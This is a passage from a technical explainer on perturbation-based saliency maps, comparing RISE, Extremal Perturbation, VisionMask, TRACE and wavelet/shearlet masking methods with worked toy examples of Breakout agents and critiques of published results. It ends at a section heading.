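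RISE handles the "either" agent much better than occlusion, which gave all three patches a score of zero. A and B stand out because some masks hide both of them. But C scores 0.75 even though it has no effect on the output. Its score is the average output over the masks that keep C, which is the same as the average over all masks. An irrelevant pixel could score zero only if the output were zero under every mask, and then the whole map would be zero.

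The floor is even higher with the original probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25. For the "either" agent, C scores about 0.59, while A and B each score 0.70. For the "both" agent, C scores about 0.36, while A and B each score about 0.48.

### Reading the colours

A RISE score means little outside its own map. The irrelevant patch scores 0.75 for the "either" agent, while an essential patch scores only 0.5 for the "both" agent. If the colour scale runs from each map's lowest score to its highest, both agents get the same picture, with A and B red and C blue. Blue then marks only the lowest score on the map, so a blue patch could be irrelevant or could count against the action.

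Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, ran into this with road signs. The scores in one map went from 0.016 to 0.023 and those in another from 0.375 to 0.550, so no single threshold could separate important pixels from unimportant ones. They subtract the average output when the pixel is hidden:

$$S'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 0]$$

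An irrelevant pixel now scores zero in expectation, and evidence against a label scores below zero. In one photograph, the necktie counted against the label "suit". The correction needs no extra runs. It weights each mask by $(M_i(\lambda) - p)/(p(1-p))$ instead of $M_i(\lambda)/p$, where $p$ is the keep probability.

For both toy agents, the corrected scores are 0.5 for A and B and 0 for C. The corrected scores are easier to read, but the two agents' maps are now identical, as they were with Shapley values. The agents' raw scores differed in overall level, which the correction removes.

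The same paper also varies the replacement value, filling hidden cells with red, green, blue, white or black and drawing a separate map for each. On one road sign, every colour lowered the classifier's confidence when it covered the white arrow, but green and blue raised it near the rim. A single map with black masks would have missed this difference. Hatakeyama and colleagues infer that the classifier relies on the arrow's shape and the rim's bluish colour.

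The high floor becomes a serious problem when a network needs very little of the image. Suppose an agent needs to see only one of seven patches, no matter which. Each of the seven scores 1, and an irrelevant patch scores $1 - 2^{-7}$, or 0.992. With 4,000 masks, the standard error of each score is about 0.016, twice the difference between the two scores, so the map would be mostly noise.

Something similar seems to happen with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* reports that RISE highlights large, random-looking areas on CLIP. Its pointing accuracy on ImageNet was 0.118, while every other method scored between 0.367 and 0.432. The paper argues that text helps CLIP compensate for missing parts of the image, so very different masks all produce high confidence. A simpler possible explanation is that the test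 gave CLIP only six labels, such as "a dog" and "a tree", and confidence can easily stay high with so few alternatives. The same could apply to a Breakout agent, which has only four actions.

### Choosing masks adaptively

Most random masks reveal little, and Petsiuk and colleagues left the use of fewer, better-chosen masks to future work. An early attempt, *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black Box Model* (2020), draws new masks in rounds, guided by the map so far. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, still draw masks at random but discard most of them afterwards. They study the similarity a network assigns to two images and build the map only from the masks that raise or lower it most. Keeping more than the top and bottom 10% hardly changed their maps. This suggests that the remaining masks add little, but discarding them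 saves no computing time, because the network has to process every masked image before the mask's effect is known.

*Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* proposes each new mask by modifying the last one it accepted, a technique from statistics known as Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Let $d$ be the gap between the output on the masked image and the output on the full one. Apart from a correction for how the candidates arise, the method accepts a new mask with probability

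$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-(d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

and always rejects it if $d_{\text{new}}$ is 0.1 or more. If the Breakout agent's probability of "right" is 0.70 on the full frame, 0.66 under the last accepted mask and 0.62 under the candidate, the chance of acceptance is $e^{-0.04}$, or 96%. A candidate that gives 0.40 is out. Once the chain has accepted a mask within the limit, any other candidate within it has at least a 90% chance, so the limit seems to do most of the selecting.

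RISE favours masks with a high output, whereas this method looks for regions that reproduce the original confidence, including anything that lowers it. On bird photographs with ResNet50, the confidence on the regions it selected differed from the original by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.233 for RISE. On ImageNet with the same network, RISE had better deletion and insertion scores (0.085 and 0.755, against 0.107 and 0.700). A variant that favours high outputs, as RISE does, came closer, with 0.093 and 0.732.

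Adaptive sampling is also slower, because each new mask depends on the result of the previous one. The chain took 61.5 seconds to produce a map. RISE took 4.2 seconds, because its masks are independent and a graphics card can process a hundred at a time.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, get around this by adapting in batches. Their method, TRACE, cuts the image into 64 segments and searches for the set of eight that, on its own, best preserves the network's output. It draws 32 random sets of eight, runs the network on each and keeps the seven best. Segments that appear often in those seven are more likely to be drawn in the next round. After five rounds, or at most 160 runs, TRACE returns the best set it has seen.

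That is a fiftieth of the 8,000 runs RISE used on ResNet50, but it produces only one set of segments and doesn't rank the rest. Gu and colleagues get a full ranking by continuing with a greedy search, which adds one segment at a time and tests all the remaining candidates at each step. On 100 photographs this took about 3,700 runs in total. The insertion score was 0.872, compared with 0.839 for greedy search alone and about 0.826 when the search started from random sets. With a single round of TRACE it was 0.846. But a single round tests only a fifth as many sets, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adapting.

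TRACE scores whole combinations of patches, so it suits the "both" agent well. If it is set to find two patches, only A and B together give an output of 1. For the "either" agent, A and C do just as well as A and B, so the answer may include an irrelevant patch. The user has to fix the size of the set in advance, and a set that is too large can include patches the agent doesn't need.

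## Extremal Perturbation: finding the smallest region that is enough

A user of TRACE has to decide in advance how many segments to keep, whereas Extremal Perturbation searches for the region's size as well as its shape. It returns the smallest region that still gives an output as high as the whole image does when everything else is blurred. Gradient descent shapes the mask, so the method uses no fixed segments or random draws.

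### Three terms and two weights

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had already searched for masks in this way. Each pixel of the mask has a value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the image unchanged and 0 blurs it fully. The method calculates how the output would change if each value changed slightly, adjusts all the values at once, and repeats this 300 times. It has two versions. The "preservation game" keeps as little of the image as possible while the output stays high. The "deletion game" removes as little as possible while making the output drop sharply.

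Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write the preservation game as

$$\max_m\; f(m \otimes x) - \lambda \|m\|_1 - \beta\, \mathcal{S}(m)$$

Here $m \otimes x$ is the image blurred according to the mask. The sum of the mask values, $\|m\|_1$, measures how much of the image the mask keeps, and $\mathcal{S}(m)$ measures how rough the mask is.

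The roughness term is needed because an unrestricted mask can change the classifier's output by adding patterns that aren't in the original image. These patterns are called explanation artifacts. For a photograph of a cup, one of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks added swirls along the rim. Another mask, which replaced pixels with a constant colour, put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Both made the classifier fail without showing what it normally relies on. To reduce artifacts further, the method learns a 28 × 28 mask and enlarges it eightfold. It also shifts the image by up to three pixels at random so that the mask can't depend on exact positions.

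With these precautions, the masks were informative. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, and blurring rectangular regions by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more than the jar of sauce. Training photographs with that label seem to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

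The weak point is the weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Suppose that in the Breakout frame the best masks covering 5%, 10% and 20% of the screen give "right" probabilities of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.70. Leaving roughness aside, and measuring size as the share of the screen kept, the objective takes these values:

| $\lambda$ | 5% kept | 10% kept | 20% kept | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 20% |
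| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 5% |

All three masks are "optimal", and nothing about the agent determines which $\lambda$ is right. Fong and colleagues object that output, size and roughness have no common unit, so masks made with different weights can't be compared. The problem is worse for Q-values, because their scale depends on how many points a game awards. If one game gives a hundred times as many points as another, the same $\lambda$ penalises size a hundred times less relative to the Q-value. Fong and Vedaldi used a size weight of $10^{-4}$ for most of their pictures and $10^{-3}$ for object localisation tests.

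### Fixing the area

Extremal Perturbation takes the size and the roughness out of the trade-off. It fixes the share $a$ of the image that the mask may keep, allows only masks from a family $\mathcal{M}$ that is smooth by construction, and maximises the output alone:

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|}{\operatorname{argmax}} f(m \otimes x)$$

where $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels. It then repeats the search for other areas and picks the smallest one at which the output reaches a threshold $f_0$:

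$$a^* = \min\{a : f(m_a \otimes x) \geq f_0\}$$

In the Breakout example, a threshold of 0.70 gives the 20% mask and 0.65 gives the 10% mask. The user still has to choose a number, but "at least 0.65" has a plain meaning, unlike $\lambda = 1$.

For ImageNet photographs and the VGG16 network, Fong and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose the areas 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
2. For each area, start from a mask that keeps everything and take 1,600 optimisation steps.
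3. Run the network on the image under each finished mask and record the class score before softmax.
4. Keep the smallest mask whose score is at least that of the untouched image.

That makes 9,600 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass, compared with 4,000 forward passes for RISE.

### Holding the mask to its area

Gradient descent can't easily obey an exact limit on area, so the method uses a penalty. It sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with the sorted values of a perfect mask, $r_a$, which are zeros for the share $1-a$ of the pixels and ones for the rest:

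$$R_a(m) = \|\operatorname{vecsort}(m) - r_a\|^2$$

For a mask of five pixels with a target area of 40%, $r_a$ is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.6, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) when sorted, and its penalty is 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the right sum but a penalty of 1.2. The penalty therefore controls the area and pushes each pixel towards fully kept or fully hidden. Because the values are sorted first, it doesn't fix which pixels are kept.

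The penalty also has a weight, but this weight has little influence on which mask the search selects. The method makes it as large as the arithmetic allows (300 at the start, doubled twice during the search), so the penalty acts as a nearly hard limit.

### Keeping it smooth

To get a smooth mask, the method optimises a small auxiliary mask $\bar m$ and spreads out its values with a kernel $k$, a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. The usual way to do this is convolution, which averages neighbouring values. If the auxiliary mask is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the kernel is (0.5, 1, 0.5), averaging gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and the pixel that should have been fully kept is now half blurred. Max-convolution takes the largest value instead of the average:

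$$m(u) = \max_{v}\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

This gives (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), so the kept pixel stays at 1. Fong and colleagues prove that this always happens, and that the finished mask never changes faster than the kernel. Intuitively, the mask is the upper outline of many overlapping bumps, and an outline can't be steeper than the steepest bump. If the kernel falls by at most 0.1 per pixel, the mask takes at least ten pixels to go from fully kept to fully hidden.

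A true maximum depends on a single pixel of the auxiliary mask, so only that pixel would receive a gradient. The method instead uses a weighted average that gives much more weight to the largest values. Smoothness conflicts slightly with the area penalty, because the penalty is zero only if every value is exactly 0 or 1, and a smooth mask has values in between at its edges. The areas are therefore approximate.

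### How evidence adds up

The method makes one mask per area, so comparing the masks from smallest to largest shows which parts of the image matter most to the network's score. At 5% of the image, the mask for a banjo kept part of the fretboard and the mask for an elephant kept a tusk. At 20%, masks tended to cover more of the object. For one photograph of a porcupine, the score was already higher with 15% of the image visible than with all of it, presumably because something in the rest lowered the score.

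Fong and colleagues checked whether the score rises with area at every step below $a^*$, and found that it does for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. They conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence monotonically. The percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because with these six areas, an image that reaches the threshold at 5% or 10% has at most one tested area below it and passes automatically. The check also has to stop at $a^*$, because the score can fall at larger areas. On the porcupine, it must eventually fall back to the original score, since a mask that keeps 100% of the image leaves it unchanged.

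In the pointing game, the method did slightly better than RISE. These are percentages of hits on the two usual sets of photographs:

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

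Grad-CAM beats Extremal Perturbation in three of the four columns with a tiny fraction of the computation. On the harder VOC photographs with ResNet50, Extremal Perturbation and RISE score almost the same, 78.7% and 78.8%. Always pointing at the centre of the image, the baseline in the first row, scores nearly 70% on VOC, so the useful range of the test is narrow.

An extremal mask is nearly binary, so it has no single highest point to use in the pointing game. Fong and colleagues therefore added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum. The table shows results for these combined maps.

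The same search works inside a network. One layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, has 528 channels, each responding to some visual feature. Using a mask with one value per channel, the search can find the smallest set of channels that preserves the class score, 25 in one example. Channels have no neighbours, so this version needs no smoothing. In the Breakout agent, the search would show which internal features the action "right" depends on, but someone would still have to work out what those features represent.

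### Would no smaller mask do?

Fong and colleagues claim that any mask smaller than the extremal mask would leave the output below the threshold. If so, a single mask would summarize the effects of a huge number of perturbations, including those nobody ran.

The claim holds only among smooth masks. Kolek and colleagues compared smooth masks with unsmoothed pixel masks on 500 ImageNet photographs. They scored each mask by dividing the share of the class probability it retained by the share of the image's information it retained, measured by entropy. The unsmoothed masks scored higher, so less information can be enough for a classifier than a smooth mask suggests. But the unsmoothed masks also created edges that weren't in the photographs. In one photograph of a barn, the mask produced an artificial barn. These artifacts are a good reason to use only smooth masks, even though smooth masks can't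 separate a fine detail from its immediate surroundings.

The claim also assumes that gradient descent found the best mask of each area. Because the output is a complicated function of the mask, the search can miss the best one and settle on a mask that is only better than similar masks. The search tries only six areas, so if $a^*$ is 20%, the 10% mask fell short but a 12% mask might have been enough. It is safer to conclude that this region is sufficient and that the search found no smaller smooth one among the areas it tried.

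### Extremal masks for the toy agents

Besides preservation, Fong and colleagues offer a deletion version, which looks for the mask whose removal lowers $f((1-m) \otimes x)$ the most, and a hybrid that maximises $f(m \otimes x) - f((1-m) \otimes x)$. The hybrid wants the region inside the mask to be enough and the region outside it to be useless. As before, the "either" agent needs one of patches A and B, the "both" agent needs the two together, and C is irrelevant. If each version returns the smallest mask that achieves its full effect, the results are:

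| Version | "Either" agent | "Both" agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | A or B | A and B |
| Deletion | A and B | A or B |
| Hybrid | A and B | A and B |

For the "either" agent, preservation keeps a single patch, but the objective doesn't determine which, so the choice depends on small details of the optimisation. If the map shows A, a reader will probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent ignores B. Deletion has to remove both patches, because the agent can still use whichever one is left. For the "both" agent, preservation has to keep both patches, while deletion only has to remove one to stop the agent.

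C never appears in these masks, although it has a substantial score in raw RISE maps. Sweeping over areas helps exclude it. A search with the area fixed at two patches could return A and C for the "either" agent, as TRACE could, but the sweep stops at one patch.

Preservation and deletion together also distinguish the two agents, which neither Shapley values nor the corrected RISE scores could do. If either patch is enough for the agent, preservation keeps one patch and deletion removes two. If the agent needs both, preservation keeps two and deletion removes one. The hybrid gives a tidier map, but its masks are the same for both agents, so it is better to run preservation and deletion separately to learn how an agent combines its evidence.

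Preservation also runs into difficulty when the action being explained is the agent's default. Suppose the Breakout agent tends to do nothing when it can't make out the screen, and "do nothing" has a probability of 0.80 on a fully blurred frame and 0.75 on the real one. An empty mask then already exceeds the threshold. That answer is correct, since the action needs no visual evidence, but it leaves the map blank. The deletion version doesn't help either, because blurring can't suppress the default action.

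### From single masks to mask networks

Unlike RISE, Extremal Perturbation needs gradients at every step and therefore access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on many agents in practice. Huber and colleagues chose the five methods in their Atari benchmark for practitioners without full access to the agent, a criterion that excludes Extremal Perturbation. The method also requires a lot of computation. At 9,600 steps per frame, an episode of 1,000 frames would take 9.6 million steps.

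Published examples of Extremal Perturbation applied to game-playing agents or robot policies are hard to find, and there may be none. Recent work on robots has used simpler masks. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) blurs random parts of a vision-language-action model's camera images. For each region, it averages the squared change in the action over the masks that hide that region. This method is close to RISE and does not optimise the mask.

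What researchers did carry over to agents is the idea of learning a mask, but with a second network that produces one for any frame. An early example comes from Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded 50,000 observations and actions from a trained agent, then trained a mask network with the loss

$$\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \pi(m_i \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i) \right\|^2 + \alpha \|m_i\|_1$$

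The agent's output on the masked frame should match its output on the full frame, and the mask should be small. This is the 2017 trade-off without the roughness term. When Shi and colleagues increased the weight $\alpha$, the masks for a simulated self-driving car narrowed to the inner edges of the lane markings and the parts of the markings closest to the car. The method turns hidden pixels black, which caused a problem in the game Tennis, where a relevant object is black. They got around this by adding a small value to every pixel.

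The agent also drove better with masked input than with the original, earning a higher average return on nine of ten maps. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the masks keep what matters and filter out what doesn't. The improvement is slightly worrying if the masks are meant to explain the agent. The agent had trained on a single map, and if it drives badly on a new one because the scenery distracts it, a faithful mask should keep the scenery. A mask network that removes the scenery would improve the driving without showing what the original agent responds to.

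Later mask networks changed what the masked frame has to reproduce. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a temporal objective, on the idea that a cause should help predict its later effects. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the masked frame to lead to the same reward, rather than the same action. In that setup, no gradient can flow back from the reward to the mask, so the mask network has to be trained with reinforcement learning.

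### VisionMask

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) begin with three criticisms of perturbation methods for agents. First, fixed rules, such as blurring a patch at regular intervals, explore only a small part of the possible changes and may miss the pixels that triggered an action. Second, the methods start afresh on each frame instead of learning from earlier ones. Third, because the methods alter each region independently, the regions they highlight may not form meaningful objects. This last criticism applies more to Greydanus and colleagues' blurred patches than to RISE's random combinations.

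Their answer, VisionMask, is a segmentation network that receives a frame and outputs one mask per available action. During training, it applies the mask for the action the agent chose, shows the agent both the kept part and the hidden part, and passes gradients back through the agent without changing it. The loss has four main parts:

- a behaviour cloning loss, which is low if the agent still chooses the same action when it sees only the kept part;
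- an entropy loss, which is low if the hidden part leaves the agent equally likely to take any action;
- an average loss, which penalises the size of the mask;
- a smoothness loss, which penalises differences between neighbouring mask values.

The first two terms amount to the hybrid version of Extremal Perturbation, and the other two bring back the penalties that Extremal Perturbation had removed, so the weights matter again. With four actions, the behaviour cloning loss is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\ln P(\text{right})$. Raising the probability of "right" from 0.70 to 0.75 lowers this loss by 0.017. If that takes a mask covering 10% of the screen instead of 5%, the size penalty rises by 0.015 at VisionMask's weight of 0.3, and the larger mask has the lower total loss. At a weight of 0.4, the penalty rises by 0.020, and the smaller mask has the lower total loss. Zuo and colleagues used the same weights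 for all their games, but the behaviour cloning loss is divided by the number of actions, which is 7 in Super Mario Bros. and 18 in Seaquest, so mask size counts for relatively more in Seaquest.

The entropy loss also relies on the assumption that an agent should be indifferent between actions when it has no evidence. This assumption fails if the agent has a strong default action, because it will favor that action whatever the mask hides.

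VisionMask still has to replace hidden pixels with something. Black pixels and blurring did not give "clear and reasonable" masks, so Zuo and colleagues switched to values that resemble each game's background, such as an empty sea for Seaquest and plain blue for Ms. Pac-Man. This helps keep the frames similar to those the agent has seen. But choosing replacement values because the masks look reasonable makes the method depend partly on plausibility, when it is supposed to measure faithfulness.

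Excluding training time, the network took 10 seconds to explain 970 frames of Super Mario Bros., compared with almost 52 minutes for RISE and more than 25 hours for LIME. Some of the masks are also persuasive. In one frame Mario moved left, and the mask marked two Piranha Plants on the pipes ahead. With the plants replaced by background, the agent jumped right instead.

The headline results are a 30.08% higher F1 score and a 14.9% higher insertion score than other methods, over Super Mario Bros. and three Atari games. F1 measures how well the agent's actions on masked frames match its actions on the full frames, combining precision and recall for each action. The per-game results show that both figures are roughly percentage-point gains over the average of LIME and RISE. Compared with RISE alone, the stronger of the two, the gains are about 22 points in F1 and 12 in insertion.

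The F1 test also measures nearly what VisionMask was trained to do. VisionMask learned to produce masks that preserve the agent's action when a particular background replaces the hidden pixels, and the test uses that same background to measure whether the action is preserved. RISE was not optimised for this. On plain accuracy, the share of frames on which the action stays the same, RISE averages 89% and VisionMask 94%. The gap is larger on F1 because it gives rare actions as much weight as common ones.

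The method of Greydanus and colleagues had an accuracy of only 17% on this test in Super Mario Bros. Its maps may have had low scores everywhere. The test uses each map directly as a mask, so such maps would replace most of the frame with background. The low accuracy would then reflect the scale of the scores more than where they are highest. This seems likelier than the explanation Zuo and colleagues suggest, that the maps included almost all pixels. That can't fully explain the result, because an agent that sees almost the whole frame should nearly always repeat its action.

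Insertion and deletion scores are fairer because they depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, but these tests also use the pixel replacement that VisionMask was trained with. VisionMask had the best insertion score in every game. Its deletion scores were good but not always the best, contrary to the paper's text. In Enduro, SARFA, a perturbation method made for game-playing agents, beat it at all three deletion levels that Zuo and colleagues report.

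## Why the maps are coarse, and what finer masks cost

A perturbation method can distinguish two parts of a picture only if some of its masks hide one and keep the other. RISE's 7 × 7 grid has cells 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel photograph and 12 pixels wide on an 84-pixel Atari frame. The Breakout ball covers only a few of the 144 pixels in its cell. Just before a bounce, the ball and part of the paddle can share a cell. A map is coarse when the smallest region the method can keep or hide on its own is much larger than the things the network might be using.

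RISE shifts its masks at random, which helps a little because a cell boundary sometimes falls between two neighbouring objects. But interpolation turns every boundary into a ramp about one cell wide, so on a photograph, two points ten pixels apart in the same row never differ in visibility by more than about 0.3. Extremal Perturbation has much the same problem because it learns its mask on a coarse grid and its kernel limits how quickly the enlarged mask can change from kept to hidden.

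### The price of smaller cells

A finer grid would make the map less coarse, but it has a drawback that a toy network can illustrate. The network's output is the share of the picture that is visible, so if the picture has $K$ equal cells, each visible cell adds $1/K$. Each of $N$ random masks keeps a cell with probability 0.5. A cell's score is the average output over the masks that keep it minus the average over the masks that hide it. The expected score is the cell's true contribution, $1/K$.

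The noise comes from all the other cells, which also switch on and off. Each adds a variance of $\frac{1}{4}(1/K)^2$, so the output varies from mask to mask with a variance of about $1/(4K)$. Each of the two averages uses about $N/2$ masks and has a variance of $1/(2KN)$, and their difference has twice that, $1/(KN)$. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{1/K}{1/\sqrt{KN}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{K}}$$

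With 49 cells and 4,000 masks, the ratio of a cell's true contribution to the noise is about 9, large enough to make the contribution clear. With single pixels the ratio is 0.28, and the noise hides the true contribution. A 32×32-pixel cell contains 1,024 pixels, so restoring the ratio to 9 would take 1,024 times as many masks, or about 4.1 million for one map.

The RISE formula published by Petsiuk and colleagues is noisier than this because it divides by the expected number of masks that leave a cell visible, $N/2$, instead of the actual number. In the toy network, a relevant cell's expected score is $1/(2K)$ above that of an irrelevant cell. The outputs are all close to 0.5, so chance variation in the number of masks alone gives each score a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. The ratio of the score difference to this standard deviation is $\sqrt{N}/K$. Halving the cell width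 divides this ratio by four, compared with only two for the on-off comparison.

| Grid on a 224-pixel image | Cell width | $\sqrt{N/K}$ | $\sqrt{N}/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 32 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| 14 × 14 | 16 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 224 × 224 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.001 |

With the published formula, single pixels would need about 4.2 billion masks to match the 7 × 7 grid. The corrected score of Hatakeyama and colleagues also relies on expected counts, so it doesn't help here. (Masking Breakout's four stacked screens separately would multiply $K$ by four again.)

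Real evidence is rarely spread evenly over a picture. If only $s$ cells carry it, $s$ replaces $K$ in both formulas. An object that fills a tenth of a photograph occupies about 5 cells of the 7 × 7 grid, which gives a comfortable on-off ratio of 28. The same object occupies about 5,000 pixels, which gives a ratio of only 0.9 if each pixel is masked separately. The ratio starts higher than it does for evenly spread evidence, but finer masks reduce it at the same rate.

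Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, varied RISE's grid on 200 photographs, with ResNet50 and 4,000 masks per map:

| Cells | Deletion, keep probability 0.5 | Insertion, keep probability 0.5 | Insertion, keep probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1257 | 0.6284 | 0.6295 |
| 25 | 0.1101 | 0.6427 | 0.6405 |
| 49 | 0.0985 | 0.6575 | 0.6476 |
| 81 | 0.0928 | 0.6611 | 0.6464 |

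Most of the improvement comes before 49 cells, and at the lower keep probability the insertion score drops slightly after that. Repeated runs agree less on finer grids. At a keep probability of 0.5, the standard deviation of the insertion score rises from 0.0145 with 16 cells to 0.0275 with 81. RISE's interpolation blurs small cells less than large ones, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of cell size. Sakowicz's rule of thumb is that grids finer than 12 × 12 give noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeds 10,000.

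### Evidence that has to survive whole

The toy network's score rises with each visible cell, but a real network may recognise a face only if most of it is visible. If a feature 64 pixels wide lines up with four of RISE's cells and counts only when complete, one mask in 16 shows it whole, or about 250 of 4,000, which is plenty. If the cells are half as wide, the same feature covers 16 of them, and only one mask in 65,536 shows it whole. There is then a 94% chance that none of the 4,000 masks does, in which case the network never responds to the feature and the map can't show it.

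A higher keep probability helps with this. At 0.9, all 16 cells survive in about 19% of masks. But duplicated evidence needs a lower one. If an agent needs only one of four cells, its output drops only when a mask hides all four, which happens once in 16 masks at a keep probability of 0.5 and once in 10,000 at 0.9. The "either" and "both" agents of the earlier sections would therefore need different settings, and a user doesn't know in advance which kind of agent is playing.

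Single-pixel masks should find the Breakout ball easily because it is so small, but they would also break up the rest of the frame. If the ball covers four pixels and each contributes separately, the on-off comparison has a ratio of about 32 with 4,000 masks. But each mask would black out half the pixels, reducing the brick wall to specks on a black background, many of them about the size of a ball.

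### What a fine mask can draw

Methods that optimise a mask don't need as many samples, because one backward pass shows how to adjust every pixel of the mask at once. The specks are a worse problem for them, though. A random mask produces a false ball only by accident, while optimisation favours one whenever it raises the output. Suppose the goal is to find the smallest region that makes the Breakout agent go right. The optimised mask could keep four pixels of a brick in a suitable place and black out everything around them. Those pixels would be enough to produce the action "right", but they would have nothing to do with why the agent went right in the original frame.

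Fong and colleagues call such masks "pathological" and exclude them by allowing only smooth ones. Kolek and colleagues object that smoothness also excludes good explanations. The pattern a classifier relies on often lies on top of or right next to patterns that don't affect its output. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, a mask that must change gradually can't include the strings without also including the child's hands behind them.

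They also turn the idea of an explanation artifact into something measurable, by defining it as an edge in the masked picture that the original doesn't have. Their hallucination score is

$$\text{HS} = \frac{\text{number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image}}{\text{number of edge pixels in the image}}$$

If a photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and masking adds 20 new ones, the score is 0.01. Kolek and colleagues find that very few artificial edges are visible at about that level.

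### Masking edges instead of pixels

Their solution is to apply the mask to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet transform rewrites a picture as averages and differences at several scales. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 8, 8, 2 and 2 has an overall average of 5. The left half is 3 above that average and the right half is 3 below, so the coarse difference is 3. The pixels within each half are equal, so both fine differences are 0. The coefficients 5, 3, 0 and 0 hold the same information as the pixels.

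Blacking out the second pixel gives 8, 0, 2, 2, which has a new edge between the first two pixels. A mask on the coefficients can't add an edge to this row. Multiplying the coarse difference by 0.5 gives 6.5, 6.5, 3.5, 3.5, which has a weaker edge in the same place, and the fine differences are zero, so they stay zero whatever the mask multiplies them by.

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduces CartoonX, a method that searches for a mask that keeps as few wavelet coefficients as possible while the classifier's output stays close to the original. Noise replaces the removed coefficients. The result is a simplified picture rather than a heat map. A few coarse coefficients can cover a large area with a smooth shade, while sharp detail takes many fine ones, so detail survives only if the classifier needs it. CartoonX blurred an SUV and some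 dogs in a photograph labelled "sports car", and the crowd in one labelled "basketball".

The remaining blur is harder to interpret. A smooth brown patch may be there because the classifier needs the colour, or only because keeping it is barely penalised. ShearletX, the method in the later paper by Kolek and colleagues, addresses this by adding a penalty on the total brightness of the explanation. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and come in many orientations. A shearlet 1/256 of the picture wide is about 1/16 of the picture long, so a curve across the picture takes roughly 16 of them, compared with 256 wavelets. *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (2026) gives the general rule for pictures made of smooth areas with curved edges: at scale $j$, the number of coefficients that matter is of order $2^j$ for wavelets and $2^{j/2}$ for shearlets.

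ShearletX works as follows:

1. Transform a 256 × 256 image into 49 layers of coefficients for different scales and orientations, each layer the size of the image.
2. Start with a mask that keeps everything. The colour channels share it, so it has 49 × 256 × 256 values, about 3.2 million.
3. Fill in for the removed coefficients with noise that has the same mean and spread as the originals at that scale and orientation. Transform the result back into an image and run the classifier. Average over 16 draws of the noise.
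4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent, for 300 steps in all.
5. Leave out the noise and transform the masked coefficients back. That picture is the explanation.

With $T$ for the shearlet transform and $u$ for the noise, the objective is

$$\max_m\; \mathbb{E}_u\left[f\big(T^{-1}(m \odot T(x) + (1-m) \odot u)\big)\right] - \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 - \lambda_2 \left\|T^{-1}(m \odot T(x))\right\|_1$$

The two weights reintroduce the trade-off that Extremal Perturbation removed. Kolek and colleagues use $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$ but say that many other combinations are possible, so the classifier does not determine how sparse the explanation should be.

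In return, ShearletX can separate properties that a pixel mask has to keep or hide together. It isolated the harp from the child, which suggests that the classifier doesn't need to see a player to recognise a harp. It also distorts colours that the classifier doesn't need. It kept the brown of a foxhound's head and the green of a frog, whereas a pixel mask could only have marked the head and the frog.

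### No new edges, in theory and in practice

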